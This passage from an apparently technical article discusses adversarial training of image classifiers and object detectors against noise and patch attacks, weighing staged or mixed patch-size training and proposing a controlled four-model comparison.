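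The number of attack steps also affects the comparison. When Wu and colleagues used 7 steps instead of 20, the face model trained to ε = 8 scored 31.5% at ε = 16 instead of 9.6%. The model trained to ε = 16 scored only 10 points higher under the weaker attack. A short attack would therefore have made training at the smaller bound look much better than it was.

### Why the noise result may not carry over to patches

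Faint noise with ε = 16 leaves most of the picture intact because it can erase differences of at most 32 levels between neighbouring areas, whereas a patch removes all the information beneath it. Starting with small patches might help a model that would otherwise fail to learn, but it can't restore the information that a large patch hides.

How much this matters depends on how much the patch covers. PatchCleanser's results on masked ImageNet photographs suggest that a patch covering a quarter of the image should often leave enough visible for the model to learn from. A patch that covers most of a person's bounding box may leave too little.

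Even a small patch can change its pixels from black to white, whereas faint noise changes each pixel only slightly, so an early training stage with small patches may not be easy. A schedule closer to gradually strengthening the noise would keep the patch's size constant and gradually raise the limit on how much it can change each pixel.

A model that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other. The face model trained in stages to ε = 16 was 48.3% accurate against patches covering 5% of the image, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary model. But on traffic signs, the same training raised accuracy from 75.9% to 86.9%.

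*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* provides some evidence about staged training, although its stages differ in the detector the patches were optimised against rather than in patch size. With three new patches per round, detectors trained only on the latest patches did worse against the previous round's patches than detectors trained on that previous round. Adding all the earlier patches to the training set removed this problem. A schedule of increasing sizes might likewise need to keep some small patches in later stages. This would be unnecessary if the large training patches were the strongest possible, because a large patch can reproduce any smaller patch within its area, but training attacks rarely find the strongest patch.

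The same study used larger patches in training than in testing. On a box twice as tall as it is wide, the training patches covered 28 to 41% of the area, and the patches in the main test covered 12.5%. The hardened detectors still recovered only part of their accuracy against newly optimised patches. However, the researchers optimised the training patches at 4.5 to 18% of such a box and then enlarged them, so the detectors were probably never trained on the most damaging large patches.

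### A fair comparison

Testing whether mixed or gradually increasing patch sizes help would require training at least four versions of one model with the same total computation: one on the smallest size, one on the largest, one on a random mixture, and one on sizes that gradually increase to the largest. All four should start from the same weights, and researchers should optimise the patches against each model throughout its training.

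A test of mixed-size training needs a control model trained only on the largest patch. A model trained on mixed sizes may resist large patches better than one trained on small patches only because its training included large patches. Mixing is useful if the mixed-size model matches the control against the largest patches and does better on clean images or against small patches.

Gradually increasing the patch size is most likely to help where training directly at a large size fails. PBCAT would be a good test case, since Li and colleagues found that larger training patches could make training collapse. If a gradual increase prevented the collapse with the same network, limited capacity and lost information would be less likely explanations for it.

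All four versions should also be tested on patches larger than any used in training. A mixed range has an upper limit too, and neither study by Gittings and colleagues tested patches above it.
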